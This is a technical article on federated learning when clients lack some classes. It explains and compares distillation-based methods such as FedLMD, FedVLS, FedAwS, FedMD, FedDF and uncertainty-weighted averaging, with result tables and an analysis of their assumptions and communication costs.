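When a client has several classes, the classes other than the correct one include some it has plenty of images of and doesn't need a teacher for. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Label-Masking Distillation*, therefore propose FedLMD, which sets the teacher's probabilities for all of the client's common classes to zero and rescales the rest. The client's own distribution still leaves out only the correct class. At a hospital where tuberculosis and pneumonia are common, the target for a tuberculosis X-ray assigns zero probability to pneumonia and divides all the probability among the eight diseases the hospital lacks. Training then lowers the pneumonia score relative to those eight.

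Lu and colleagues also tried FedLMD without a teacher. They replaced its output with a constant that gives every rare or missing class an equal share. Such a target contains no knowledge of what any class looks like. They ran these tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05:

| Local training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 33.0% |
| Ordinary distillation from the global model | 40.5% |
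| Label smoothing (a small fixed target for every wrong class) | 42.7% |
| FedLMD without a teacher | 45.1% |
| FedNTD | 47.0% |
| FedLMD | 50.5% |

The constant target produced 12 of FedLMD's 17 points of improvement, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from keeping the missing classes' scores from collapsing. Only about 5 points came from the global model's predictions. Label smoothing even beat ordinary distillation, although it gives every wrong class the same target.

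The gains also depended on the network. The table's results are for a small convolutional network. With ResNet-8 and MobileNet, FedLMD improved on FedAvg by only about 4 points and stayed below 35%.

### FedVLS step by step

Guo and colleagues restrict the teacher further, to classes that are entirely missing. In their method, FedVLS, a client trains as follows.

1. It receives the global model, keeps an unchanged copy as the teacher and lists its missing classes.
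2. For each image, it computes a cross-entropy in which each class counts in proportion to p(c), its share of the client's data: L_cal = −log [ p(y) exp(z_y) / Σ_c p(c) exp(z_c) ]. As in FedLC, a missing class drops out, because its share is zero.
3. It takes both models' logits for the missing classes alone and converts each set into probabilities that add up to one, q^g for the teacher and q for its own model. The distillation loss is L_dis = Σ q^g_c log(q^g_c / q_c), summed over the missing classes.
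4. It penalises high scores for wrong classes. For each class c, it averages exp(z_c) over its data, counting images of c as zero, and takes the logarithm. The sum of these terms, each multiplied by p(c), is L_logit. Common classes have the largest weights, so this mainly stops the model from mistaking rare classes for common ones.
5. It minimises L_cal + λ L_dis + L_logit and sends the resulting weights to the server, which averages them as in FedAvg.

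Step 3 preserves the differences between the missing classes' logits but not their overall level. Suppose the teacher gives emphysema, fibrosis and asthma logits of 2, 1 and 0 on some X-ray, and the client's model gives −3, −4 and −5. A softmax over the three classes turns both sets into 67%, 24% and 9%, so the distillation loss is zero even though the client's model will hardly ever predict any of the three. With one missing class, the two distributions are always identical, so the distillation loss has no effect. FedVLS therefore relies on the other two terms to keep the missing classes competitive. L_cal doesn't push them down, and L_logit pushes down the classes they compete with.

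To see what happens inside one client, Guo and colleagues took a trained global model and gave it to a client with 3,338 CIFAR-10 images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The client had no images of the other six classes. Averaging their accuracies for the individual classes gives:

| Model | Six missing classes | Four own classes | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model before local training | 79.8% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
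| After FedAvg | 0% | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| After FedAvg with ordinary distillation | 1.9% | 84.9% | 35.1% |
| After FedNTD | 15.5% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| After FedVLS | 49.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |

A client that had learned only its own four classes could reach at most 40% on the full test. With FedVLS, this client's model scored well above that, though it scored 3 points lower on its own classes than with FedNTD. Local training still removed more than a third of the global model's accuracy on the missing classes. Guo and colleagues credit the smaller set of classes in the distillation term, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect because FedVLS also uses a different cross-entropy and the L_logit penalty.

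Guo and colleagues compared the methods' global models on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. All ten took part in each of 100 rounds and made ten passes over their data per round. The last column shows results when each client holds two blocks of data, each containing a single class.

| Method | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 0.05 | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.5% | 82.0% | 62.9% | 44.6% |
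| FedRS | 92.6% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 42.2% |
| FedLC | 92.0% | 82.2% | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| FedNTD | 92.5% | 83.2% | 68.7% | 67.4% |
| FedLMD | 92.5% | 83.1% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| FedVLS | 92.7% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 68.0% |

At a parameter of 0.5, the choice of method hardly matters. The differences between methods grow as more classes go missing, and the three methods that use a teacher take a clear lead. FedVLS is 5 points ahead of FedLMD at a parameter of 0.05 but slightly behind it with two blocks per client.

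On other datasets at 0.05, FedVLS scored 65.7% against FedAvg's 62.1% on CIFAR-100, 45.2% against 35.2% on TinyImageNet (small photos in 200 classes), and 83.2% against 71.1% on AG News (news texts).

Guo and colleagues then removed the distillation and L_logit terms in turn, again at 0.05:

| Terms used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (FedLC) | 57.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
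| L_logit only | 70.3% | 64.2% | 39.0% |
| L_dis only | 71.5% | 65.3% | 44.9% |
| Both | 75.7% | 65.7% | 45.2% |

Distillation produces most of the improvement on the two datasets with many classes, where adding L_logit gains less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, L_logit alone is almost as good as distillation alone, although it uses nothing from the global model. This fits Lu and colleagues' result with the constant target. The 18-point improvement on CIFAR-10 is measured from FedLC, which scored 6 points below FedAvg, so the improvement over FedAvg is about 12 points.

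### One class per client

In face recognition, each user may be a separate class, and each phone holds images of only one face. Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels*. A class's weight vector can help identify the person, so in their setting the server also restricts each client to the vector for its own class. The client therefore can't push the other classes' vectors away during training.

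This creates the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues scale the features h and the weight vectors to length one, so that w_y · h measures the angle between them, and each client minimises

max(0, 0.9 − w_y · h)²

Each client's loss measures only how far its images are from its class vector. All the clients can therefore reach a loss of zero if the network maps every image to the same point and every class vector moves there too, but the model then can't distinguish between classes.

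Their method, FedAwS (for "federated averaging with spreadout"), has the server keep the classes apart. It averages the feature networks as usual, but takes each class vector directly from the client that trained it. It then moves the vectors by gradient descent on a spreading term:

Σ_c Σ_{c'≠c} max(0, ν − d(w_c, w_c'))²

The distance d is one minus the dot product of the two vectors. Any pair closer than ν adds to the loss, so the server pushes the two vectors apart, and it needs no images to do this.

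Yu and colleagues justify the method by bounding the share of misclassified images. Let ε be the average distance between an image's features and its class vector, and ρ the smallest distance between two class vectors. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, an image can be closer to a wrong class vector than to its own only if it lies at least ρ/2 from its own. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 2ε/ρ. The method keeps this bound low because the clients reduce ε and the server keeps ρ large. For example, if images lie 0.1 from their class vectors on average and class vectors are at least 1 apart, at most 20% of images can be misclassified.

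They compared FedAwS with ordinary training on all classes and with a simpler alternative, in which the class vectors keep their random starting values:

| Dataset and network | Training on all classes | FedAwS | Fixed random vectors | Clients' loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | 88.4% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 68.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% | 1.0% |
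| AmazonCat (13,330 product labels) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.1% | 3.4% |
| WikiLSHTC (325,056 article labels) | 54.1% | 37.2% | 7.9% | 7.6% |

Training with only the clients' loss gives chance accuracy on the image datasets, as the collapse argument predicts. Fixed random class vectors do surprisingly well there, because ten random directions in a 64-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, preventing the collapse matters far more than learning good positions for the classes. With thousands of labels, random positions are not good enough, and on WikiLSHTC even FedAwS performs far worse than ordinary training.

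These results show that methods that share weights can work even when each client has only one class. They are weaker evidence about long local training, because the algorithm as Yu and colleagues write it takes one gradient step per client in each round, with all clients taking part. They don't report how many local steps they used on CIFAR. With a single step, FedAvg with full softmax would also match training on the pooled data. FedAwS adds a way to train when clients can't see one another's class vectors.

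### Reshaping features and joining encoders

FedMR, from Fan and colleagues (2023), changes the features that clients learn. A client with few classes can tell them apart using very few distinctions between images, so its features may collapse into a small part of the available space. FedMR adds one loss term that spreads each class's features over more dimensions and another that keeps a margin between classes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it scored only slightly higher than FedAvg, with 63.5% against 62.9% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05 and 46.6% against 44.6% with two blocks per client.

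FedConcat (Diao et al., 2024) changes how the server combines models. It groups clients with similar class mixtures and averages encoders only within each group. The final model runs every group's encoder on the input, concatenates their features into h = [h_1, h_2, …, h_G], and applies a classifier that all clients train together. It therefore keeps an encoder that distinguishes lung diseases well, even if another group's encoder never learned to.

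In Guo and colleagues' tests, FedConcat beat FedAvg by 17 points with two blocks per client, reaching 62.0%, but by only 1.4 points at 0.05, where it reached 64.3%. Its drawback is that the model grows with the number of groups. The shared classifier also has to learn from clients that lack most of the classes.

### What the global model cannot pass on

FedNTD, FedLMD and FedVLS can preserve only what the global model, which serves as the teacher, has already learned. In the first round of training from scratch, its weights are random, so its scores for emphysema are meaningless. A hospital with emphysema cases must first contribute knowledge of the disease, and the averaged model must retain it, before these methods can protect it at the other hospitals. If averaging erases that knowledge, the other hospitals will train their models to match a global model that doesn't recognise emphysema.

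*FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that exchanges predictions, includes a severe test in which each of ten clients had one CIFAR-10 class. Training lasted 15 rounds, with 20 local passes per round. FedAvg, FedRS, FedLC, FedMR, FedConcat and FedVLS all reached 12.7% accuracy or less, where guessing gives 10%. With two classes per client, several of these methods reached between 28% and 41%.

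FedVLS's failure follows almost directly from its loss. If a client has only one class, that class's share p(y) is 1 and all others are zero, so the fraction in L_cal equals 1. L_cal is then zero whatever the model predicts, and the client learns nothing from its labels. L_logit is undefined because the client has no images of any other class to average over. That leaves only distillation from a global model that started out random. FedLC has a similar problem because its loss leaves out every class except the client's own.

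Ye and colleagues didn't test FedNTD or FedLMD, which can still learn from a single class because they keep the ordinary cross-entropy. Their result also doesn't show that averaging must fail when each client has only one class. Zhao and colleagues' FedAvg clients also had one CIFAR-10 class each and reached 44% accuracy, but they averaged 500 times, with as few as 50 local steps between rounds. Ye and colleagues' clients averaged 15 times, with about 1,400 steps between rounds.

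FedAwS and *OvA-LP* did far better with one class per client, and both used something besides averaging to help keep the classes apart. In FedAwS, the server takes each class vector from the client that has the class, then spreads the vectors apart. In *OvA-LP*, the pretrained encoder separates many of the classes before any client starts training.

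## How can shared predictions teach a client about classes it has never seen?

Under FedAvg, what one hospital learns about emphysema reaches the others only if averaging the weights preserves it. Federated distillation passes on this knowledge through predictions instead. Each client runs its model on a public dataset that all clients can see and sends the server its class scores for each example. The server combines the scores into one prediction per example, and each client trains its own model to match these predictions. The group thus acts as the teacher, a role filled in Hinton and colleagues' experiment by a model that had seen every digit.

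Since clients exchange no weights, their networks can have different designs. Li and Wang developed FedMD to allow this, for hospitals and companies that want to build models for their own needs and keep the details secret.

### The FedMD algorithm

Suppose there are m clients, and client k has a model f_k. FedMD runs as follows.

1. **Pre-train.** Each client trains its model on the public dataset, which has labels, until accuracy stops improving. It then trains on its own private data.
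2. **Communicate.** Each client computes its class scores f_k(x) for the public examples x and sends them to the server.
3. **Aggregate.** The server averages the scores for each example: f̃(x) = (1/m) Σ_k f_k(x).
4. **Distribute.** Each client downloads the combined predictions f̃(x).
5. **Digest.** Each client trains its model to match f̃(x) on the public examples.
6. **Revisit.** Each client trains on its private data again for a few passes.

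Pre-training happens once, and steps 2 to 6 make up a round. To limit communication, the server picks a new random subset of the public dataset each round. Li and Wang used subsets of 5,000 examples in their experiments.

The clients send logits, without applying softmax. Hinton and colleagues had shown that matching logits is a limiting case of distillation. Let z_c be the student's logit for class c and v_c the teacher's, and suppose each model's logits average zero over the C classes. If the temperature T is high compared with the logits, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to z_c is approximately

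(z_c − v_c) / (C T²)

This is proportional to the gradient of a squared difference between the logits, so small probabilities count for much more than they do at T = 1. In one of their examples, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another may have the reverse. The logits for 3 and 7 differ by 6.9 in both cases. But ordinary training hardly constrains very low logits, so some of these differences may be noise. Li and Wang expected the choice between logits and softened probabilities to matter little.

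In the digest step, a client picks up knowledge from the other clients, but the revisit step then trains it on its own few classes or subclasses, which can make it forget the rest. Li and Wang sometimes saw a model's accuracy drop and then recover within a couple of rounds. They advise using fewer passes in the revisit step and larger batches in the digest step. A client's measured accuracy on the classes or subclasses it lacks may also depend on which step it has just finished.

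### The subclass experiment

Li and Wang's hardest test used private data from six of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five subclasses. Each of the ten clients had 20 images per superclass, all from a single subclass, but had to assign test images from any subclass to the right superclass. The public dataset was CIFAR-10, and each client had a different convolutional network, with two to four convolutional layers.

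Li and Wang list the superclasses they used as numbers 0 to 5. In CIFAR-100's standard numbering, these are aquatic mammals, fish, flowers, food containers, fruit and vegetables, and household electrical devices, so the wolves and lions in their example were apparently not part of the test. CIFAR-10 has no pictures from these six superclasses. A client with tulips could pass on what it had learned about them to a client with roses only through its scores for pictures of things like trucks, frogs and horses.

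For comparison, Li and Wang trained each network on the pooled private data of all ten clients. Accuracy ranged from 47.8% to 59.1%, against about 17% for guessing, so the task is hard even when clients can share everything. In the i.i.d. version, each client had three images of each of six subclasses and had to name the subclass. The same networks reached 78% to 85% with pooled data in this version, although they had only 180 training images instead of 1,200.

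Li and Wang report that collaboration improved clients' accuracy by about 20% on average over what they achieved alone, across all tasks, including handwritten letters. Clients usually ended up only a few percent below the pooled results. The final scores for the subclass test appear only as curves, so the exact gain on that test is unknown.

The simplest of the ten networks did better in the subclass test with FedMD than with pooled data. Li and Wang don't explain why, but one possible reason is that pooled training used only hard labels, while FedMD also gave this network the scores of the other nine, most of which were stronger. The small MNIST network that Hinton and colleagues trained benefited similarly from a larger network's scores.

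Weak models can also lower everyone's accuracy. This tended to happen when Li and Wang added much less accurate networks and weighted them equally with the others. A weighted average, f̃(x) = Σ_k c_k f_k(x), reduces the damage, and in the CIFAR experiments Li and Wang slightly lowered the weights of two weaker models. But a single weight per client can't help when a generally good model scores an example from a class it has never seen.

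### How scores for a cat can help to recognise a lion

Suppose two clients' networks describe pictures with the same three features: a dog-like muzzle, a cat-like face and hooves. One client has only wolves as its examples of large carnivores, and its weight vector for that class is (2, 0, −1). The other has only lions, and its vector is (0, 2, −1). The public dataset has a dog with features (1, 0, 0), a cat with (0, 1, 0) and a horse with (0, 0, 1). The scores for "large carnivore" are:

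| Public picture | Wolf client | Lion client | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Horse | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The wolf client now trains its weight vector to match the combined predictions. Only the vector (1, 1, −1) matches them exactly. A lion with features (0, 1, 0) now gets a score of 1 from this client instead of 0, although the client has never seen a lion. The client's score for a wolf has fallen from 2 to 1, but the revisit step can raise it again.

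The same argument works for any number of features. A logit is w_c · h, so if the features stay fixed, the teacher's logits on enough different pictures determine the whole vector w_c. None of the pictures has to belong to class c, but they do have to vary in the features that matter. With only the dog and the horse, the wolf client would learn nothing about cat-like faces.

FedMD's networks don't meet this argument's assumptions. They have different designs, so they compute different features, and those features change during training. Two such networks can agree on 5,000 pictures of trucks and frogs and still disagree about a tulip. The argument shows that the scores can contain the missing knowledge, but we need experiments to find out whether another network will learn it from them.

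Some of the evidence comes from ordinary distillation. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used a teacher whose predictions changed little when the colours of an image changed. The teacher's student also became less sensitive to colour. Another student, trained on soft labels constructed from the correct class without a teacher, improved only marginally on this measure. The teacher's scores therefore pass on something about how it processes images, which soft labels in general do not.

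*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a more extreme case, which Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. They gave a teacher network extra outputs besides the ten for the digits and trained it on MNIST using only the digit outputs. A student network then learned to reproduce only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores. Yet according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student that learned from three such outputs classified more than 50% of test digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%.

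This effect probably doesn't explain FedMD's results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, which networks of different designs cannot do. It is also unclear how the effect works in small image networks. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested one explanation by training only the constants that the student's layers add to their outputs, and accuracy stayed close to chance. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) notes that researchers still don't know exactly what knowledge soft labels contain or how to measure it reliably.

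FedMD's clients may therefore have learned missing subclasses from one another, as in the wolf example, but this is a conjecture. Their accuracy could also have risen because averaging cancels some of the clients' individual errors. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gain of this kind when each of 20 clients had 100 images of every CIFAR-10 class. Clients reached 42.4% accuracy alone and 58.0% after one round of distillation. To separate the two effects in the subclass test, researchers would have to report accuracy on only the unseen subclasses, before and after the exchange.

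### Later tests of missing subclasses and classes

In *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, Sun and Lyu (2020) repeated Li and Wang's set-up with a variant of FedMD. To protect privacy, each client drew a random sample of its private images once and trained only on that. All ten clients also started from the same pretrained model. After 20 rounds, average accuracy was 53.2% on the subclass task and 75.1% on the i.i.d. task. Sun and Lyu attribute the difference to the single subclass per client, since pictures of wolves hardly help a model classify lions.

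The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the 22-point gap doesn't measure how badly the exchange of predictions failed. In Li and Wang's experiment, even networks trained on the clients' pooled data averaged 82.6% on the i.i.d. task and 56.5% on the subclass task, a gap of 26 points.

Sun and Lyu don't report what their clients scored on the subclass task before collaborating, so it is unclear how much the exchange contributed to the 53.2% average. If the test set contains the five subclasses equally, a client that gets 90% on its own subclasses needs only 44% on the other four to reach this average. The ResNet-18 that Su and colleagues tested scored 44.8% on unseen CIFAR-100 subclasses without any communication. It had to choose among 20 classes instead of six, but it had far more training images.

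They also compared three kinds of message on the i.i.d. task. With ten clients, accuracy was 74.6% when clients sent logits, 74.9% when they sent probabilities and 75.1% when they sent only the predicted class (a hard label). Even with hard labels, the server averages the ten answers, so if seven clients choose one class and three another, the target is 70% and 30%. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that the scores for wrong classes are unimportant. The clients in this test also had examples of every class, so the result doesn't show that hard labels are enough to teach a missing one.

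Other researchers have studied subclasses without testing FedMD's approach. *Disentangling data distribution for Federated Learning* (2024) uses all 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, as well as DomainNet, with 345 classes in five visual styles each. Clients know only the broader label, and the paper treats each subclass or style as a separate distribution. *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) considers clients that label at different levels of detail, so one may label an image "dog" and another "poodle". The clients jointly train classifiers for the branches of a class hierarchy and do not compare predictions on public examples.

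There is clearer evidence that shared predictions can teach a client about its missing classes. Kovalchuk and colleagues gave each of 20 clients k CIFAR-10 classes and used 5,000 unlabelled images from all ten classes as the public dataset. With plain averaging, as in FedMD, clients reached a best average accuracy of 65.3% at k = 5. This is well above the k/C ceiling of 50%, so these clients must have learned to recognise some of their missing classes. At k = 2, accuracy was 21.7%, barely above the 20% ceiling. In that setting, an average of 16 of the 20 clients have no examples of a given class, but their predictions count as much as those of the four that do.

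### Average outputs for each label

A year before FedMD, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, proposed a method they called federated distillation, which needs no public dataset. Each client averages its model's output probabilities over all its training images of a label. With C classes, this gives a table of C rows, each with C probabilities. The server averages the corresponding rows from the other clients and sends the result back. When the client trains on an image with label y, its loss is

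L = −log p_y − γ Σ_c F_{y,c} log p_c

Here F_{y,c} is the average probability that the other clients' models assign to class c for images of class y, and γ sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose the row for tuberculosis gives 90% to tuberculosis, 8% to pneumonia and 2% to emphysema. A hospital without emphysema cases uses this row as the target for every tuberculosis X-ray. The 2% helps keep its emphysema score from collapsing, much like the constant target in Lu and colleagues' experiment. But the hospital can't learn from it which X-rays look more like emphysema, because averaging has removed the differences between individual images. The hospital never uses the emphysema row because it has no images with that label.

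Jeong and colleagues therefore combined their method with synthetic data. Clients upload a few images of the classes they are short of, and the server gathers similar images, for example through an image search. The server trains an image generator on these images, and clients download the generator to fill the gaps in their data. A client with no images of a class would need others to supply the first examples.

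The experiments used MNIST with up to ten clients. Each client began with 2,000 images but kept only five of each of three digits, so these digits were very rare but not missing. With ten clients, sharing average outputs gave 75.2% accuracy, and adding synthetic data raised this to 86.4%. Averaging weights did better, reaching 90.6% without synthetic data and 92.6% with it. When the digit 2 was rare, a client training alone recognised only 3.6% of the test 2s. Combining synthetic data with shared outputs raised this to above 70%.

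### Distillation at the server

In FedMD, clients send predictions, and each client trains its own model on the combined predictions. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedDF, which moves this training to the server.

1. Clients train the global model on their own data and send back their weights, as in FedAvg.
2. The server averages the weights to get a starting model.
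3. The server runs all the clients' models on unlabelled examples and averages their logits.
4. It trains the starting model to match these averages and sends the result to the clients.

If S is the set of clients in the round and w_k are the weights from client k, the server minimises the following loss over its examples x:

L(w) = KL( softmax( (1/|S|) Σ_{k∈S} f(w_k, x) ) ‖ softmax( f(w, x) ) )

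KL(q ‖ p) stands for Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c), the same measure of difference that FedNTD and FedVLS use.

FedDF changes how the server merges the clients' models, but clients still train as in FedAvg. The global model may learn about emphysema this way, but a hospital's copy can still lose that knowledge during the next local training. FedMD uses the shared predictions to train the model that each client keeps. The two methods also have different aims. Lin and colleagues measure the accuracy of FedDF's global model, whereas FedMD has no global model.

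FedDF's public examples need no labels. FedMD pre-trains on a labelled public dataset, so its networks need outputs for the public classes as well as the private ones. Lin and colleagues give this as one reason for not comparing the two methods directly.

A test of FedDF on CIFAR-10 used 20 clients, eight of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.1, each participating client made 40 passes over its data per round, and the server used CIFAR-100 images for distillation.

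| What the server does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Averages the weights (FedAvg) | 62.4% |
| Distils into the previous round's global model | 62.9% |
| Averages the weights, then distils (FedDF) | 71.8% |

Distillation without averaged weights was hardly better than averaging alone, and most of the gain came from combining the two. FedMD can't start from averaged weights because its clients use different networks. When the server used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, FedDF's accuracy fell to 57.3%, below FedAvg's.

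In another test with the same Dirichlet parameter and tuned learning rates, FedDF reached 75% accuracy in about 39 rounds, while FedAvg took about 325. Long local training generally helped FedDF, but with it FedAvg stopped improving or got worse. Lin and colleagues explain that averaging several models' predictions works better when the models differ.

FedDF also works when clients use different network designs. The server keeps one global model for each design and averages weights only among clients that use that design. It then distils the average logits of all the clients' models into each global model. This lets a client with a small network learn from one with a large network, but the server needs every client's design and weights.

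### What the messages cost

A client that sends weights transmits one number per weight in each round. A client that sends predictions transmits one number per public example and class. Kovalchuk and colleagues compared the totals for a small language model that sorts questions from the website Yahoo Answers into ten topics. The client sends four-byte numbers for 2,000 public examples in each of 25 rounds:

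2,000 examples × 10 classes × 4 bytes × 25 rounds = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB

SCAFFOLD, which exchanges weights and adds correction terms to keep clients from drifting apart, needed only five rounds but sent about 172 MB per client. The language model has about 4.3 million weights, so one copy takes 17.2 MB. The total equals about two copies per round, which would fit SCAFFOLD's practice of sending a correction along with each weight.

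Jeong and colleagues reported an even larger difference, because average outputs for ten labels amount to only 100 numbers. Their totals count both directions.

| Task | Message | Rounds | Total per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Predictions on 2,000 examples | 25 | 2 MB |
| Yahoo Answers | Weights (SCAFFOLD) | 5 | 172 MB |
| CIFAR-100 | Predictions on 5,000 examples | 25 | 50 MB |
| CIFAR-100 | Weights (SCAFFOLD) | 5 | 468 MB |
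| MNIST | Average outputs per label | 16 | 0.013 MB |
| MNIST | Average outputs, plus an image generator | 16 | 6 MB |
| MNIST | Weights | 16 | 154 MB |

FedDF saves nothing per round compared with FedAvg, since its clients still send weights. Its saving comes from needing fewer rounds.

The 2 MB for Yahoo Answers covers only the predictions that a client sends. Downloading the combined predictions doubles the total. Clients also need the public examples. For CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, 5,000 uncompressed images take about 15 MB, which is three times as much as 25 rounds of predictions for ten classes.

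The advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, from a factor of 86 on Yahoo Answers to a factor of nine on CIFAR-100. With 5,000 public examples and a ResNet-18 (about 11.7 million weights), one round of predictions would be as large as one copy of the weights at about 2,300 classes. Sending only the predicted class, as Sun and Lyu recommend, would avoid this growth. For Yahoo Answers, one byte per example would be enough, for a total of 50 kB.

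Sending less data is only useful if the resulting models are accurate enough. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that SCAFFOLD was as accurate as their methods or slightly better at "low heterogeneity", which they define as four or fewer classes per client, and that their methods matched or beat it with five or more. But clients with four or fewer classes have the more skewed data in their experiments. If the class counts are right and the "low heterogeneity" label is wrong, SCAFFOLD sent more data but gave equal or slightly better accuracy where clients lacked the most classes.

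## What happens when clients give predictions on classes they do not know?

Suppose 20 clients hold two CIFAR-10 classes each, so that four clients have each class, and all of them receive the same public picture of a cat. The four clients with cats give "cat" a probability of 0.9. Four others have dogs but no cats. A cat looks more like a dog than like anything else they have trained on, so they give "dog" 0.95. The remaining 12 have neither animal and divide their probability among trucks, frogs and so on. Plain averaging gives

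- cat: 4 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.18
- dog: 4 × 0.95 / 20 = 0.19

The combined prediction ranks "dog" first, and all 20 clients then train to match it, including the four that had the right answer.

Averaging the clients' predictions is useless when each client has only one class. A client that has only cats can bring its training loss close to zero by predicting "cat" for every picture. If there are ten classes with two clients each, and every client does this, the average is 10% for every class on every picture.

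A client with only dogs and trucks learns to judge which of the two a picture shows, so 95% "dog" is a sensible prediction for a cat given the client's data. Softmax also hides how weak the evidence was, because logits of 9 for dog and 6 for truck give the same 95% as logits of 1 and −2 (if the other classes' logits are far lower). To combine predictions well, the server needs some other sign of whether a client has learned the class in the picture.

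### Bias, variance and an error floor

Kovalchuk and colleagues analysed how errors in the combined prediction affect the clients that train on it. For a public example x, client i gives the probabilities q_i(x), and the server computes p(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) q_i(x), with weights that add up to one. Let p*(x) be the prediction of the model that minimises the average loss over all clients' private data. Then

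E‖p − p*‖² ≤ B² + σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) χ)

The terms are:

- B², the squared bias. This is the error that clients make systematically, so it remains however many times they retrain.
- σ², a limit on the variance of a single client's error.
- ρ, a limit on the correlation between different clients' errors.
- χ, the average of Σ_i w_i(x)², which measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1/20 when 20 clients count equally and 1 when a single client decides.

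Equal weights minimize χ, so plain averaging is the best way to cancel random errors, but it does not reduce bias. In the cat example, suppose p* gives "cat" a probability of 1. The squared distance from p* is about 0.76 for the average of all 20 clients and about 0.01 for the average of the four cat clients. Using only those four raises χ from 0.05 to 0.25. With σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance term would grow from 0.024 to 0.040, an increase much smaller than the drop in squared distance. If every client had nine of the ten classes, there would be little bias to remove, and other weights would be unlikely to do much better than equal ones.

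The error in the combined prediction also limits how far training can get. Clients run gradient descent on the public examples, but the aim is to reduce F, the average loss on the private data. After T steps with learning rate γ, the expected squared gradient of F, at a step picked at random, is at most

2 (F_0 − F_min) / (T γ (1 − m)) + L γ ν² / (1 − m) + ζ² / (1 − m)

Here F_0 is the loss at the start, F_min is the lowest possible loss, L is a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and ν² is the noise from training in small batches. The quantities m and ζ² limit how far the distillation gradient can differ from the gradient of F. Taking more steps shrinks the first term and taking smaller steps shrinks the second, but neither affects the third, which is the error floor.

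ζ² itself has two parts. One is proportional to E‖p − p*‖², so better weights lower it. The other reflects the mismatch between the distillation task and the clients' own losses, and it would remain even if the combined predictions were perfect.

The analysis assumes that all clients use the same network and covers a single phase of distillation with fixed targets. Kovalchuk and colleagues point out that they can't guarantee improvement from one round to the next. The formula is only an upper bound, so a poor combined prediction may do less harm than it allows.

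### Weighting clients by how familiar a picture looks

To reduce the bias, Kovalchuk and colleagues propose uncertainty-weighted averaging, or UWA. It uses the logits, whose overall level softmax discards.

1. Each client sets aside 20% of its private data, trains on the rest and computes its model's logits on the part it set aside.
2. For each of its k classes, the client records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every logit. These define one bell-shaped cluster per class.
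3. For each public example, the log-density ℓ_i(x) = log [ (1/k) Σ_c N(z_i(x); μ_{i,c}, σ²_{i,c}) ] measures how close the client's logits z_i(x) are to its clusters, where N is the normal density.
4. The server gives client i the weight w_i(x) = exp(ℓ_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j(x)).

Suppose a client trained on dogs but not cats has a dog logit that averages 9 on real dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the logit is 6 for a cat image. If the other logits are typical of a dog, the density for the cat image is e^(−4.5), or about 1%, of its value for a typical dog. The client still assigns "dog" a probability of 95%, but its prediction gets very little weight because the density is so low.

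In their algorithm, clients send the server their density models and softmax probabilities. Probabilities don't determine the logits, so clients would also have to send the logits or compute the densities themselves. Because the density model has one cluster per class, the server can also see how many classes a client holds, and the cluster means would usually show which ones.

The weights can become extremely uneven because the log-density adds up deviations over all C logits. If each of ten logits is one standard deviation from its mean, the density falls by a factor of e^5, or about 150. With 100 logits, the factor is e^50. Kovalchuk and colleagues observed sharply peaked weights, mainly in early rounds, and suspect that the clients' models had overfitted. Their smoothed version, sUWA, multiplies every ℓ_i(x) by τ = 0.25 before computing the weights, which reduces the factor of 150 to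 3.5. Setting τ = 0 gives plain averaging.

The densities of different clients are also not on a common scale. If two clients know cats equally well but one has logits with half the spread, its density at the centre of its cluster is 2^10, or 1,024, times the other's, so it gets almost all the weight. Smoothing reduces the ratio to 5.7. If all clients were equally likely sources and their densities described the same measurement, w_i(x) would, by Bayes' theorem, be the probability that x came from client i's data. But each density describes the outputs of a different network.

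According to the main text, the density model uses the 20% of the data that the client doesn't train on, but according to the appendix, it uses augmented copies of the private training data. The difference could matter because networks usually give more extreme logits on images they have trained on. A density model fitted to those logits would make new images of a familiar class look unfamiliar.

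### What the weights achieve

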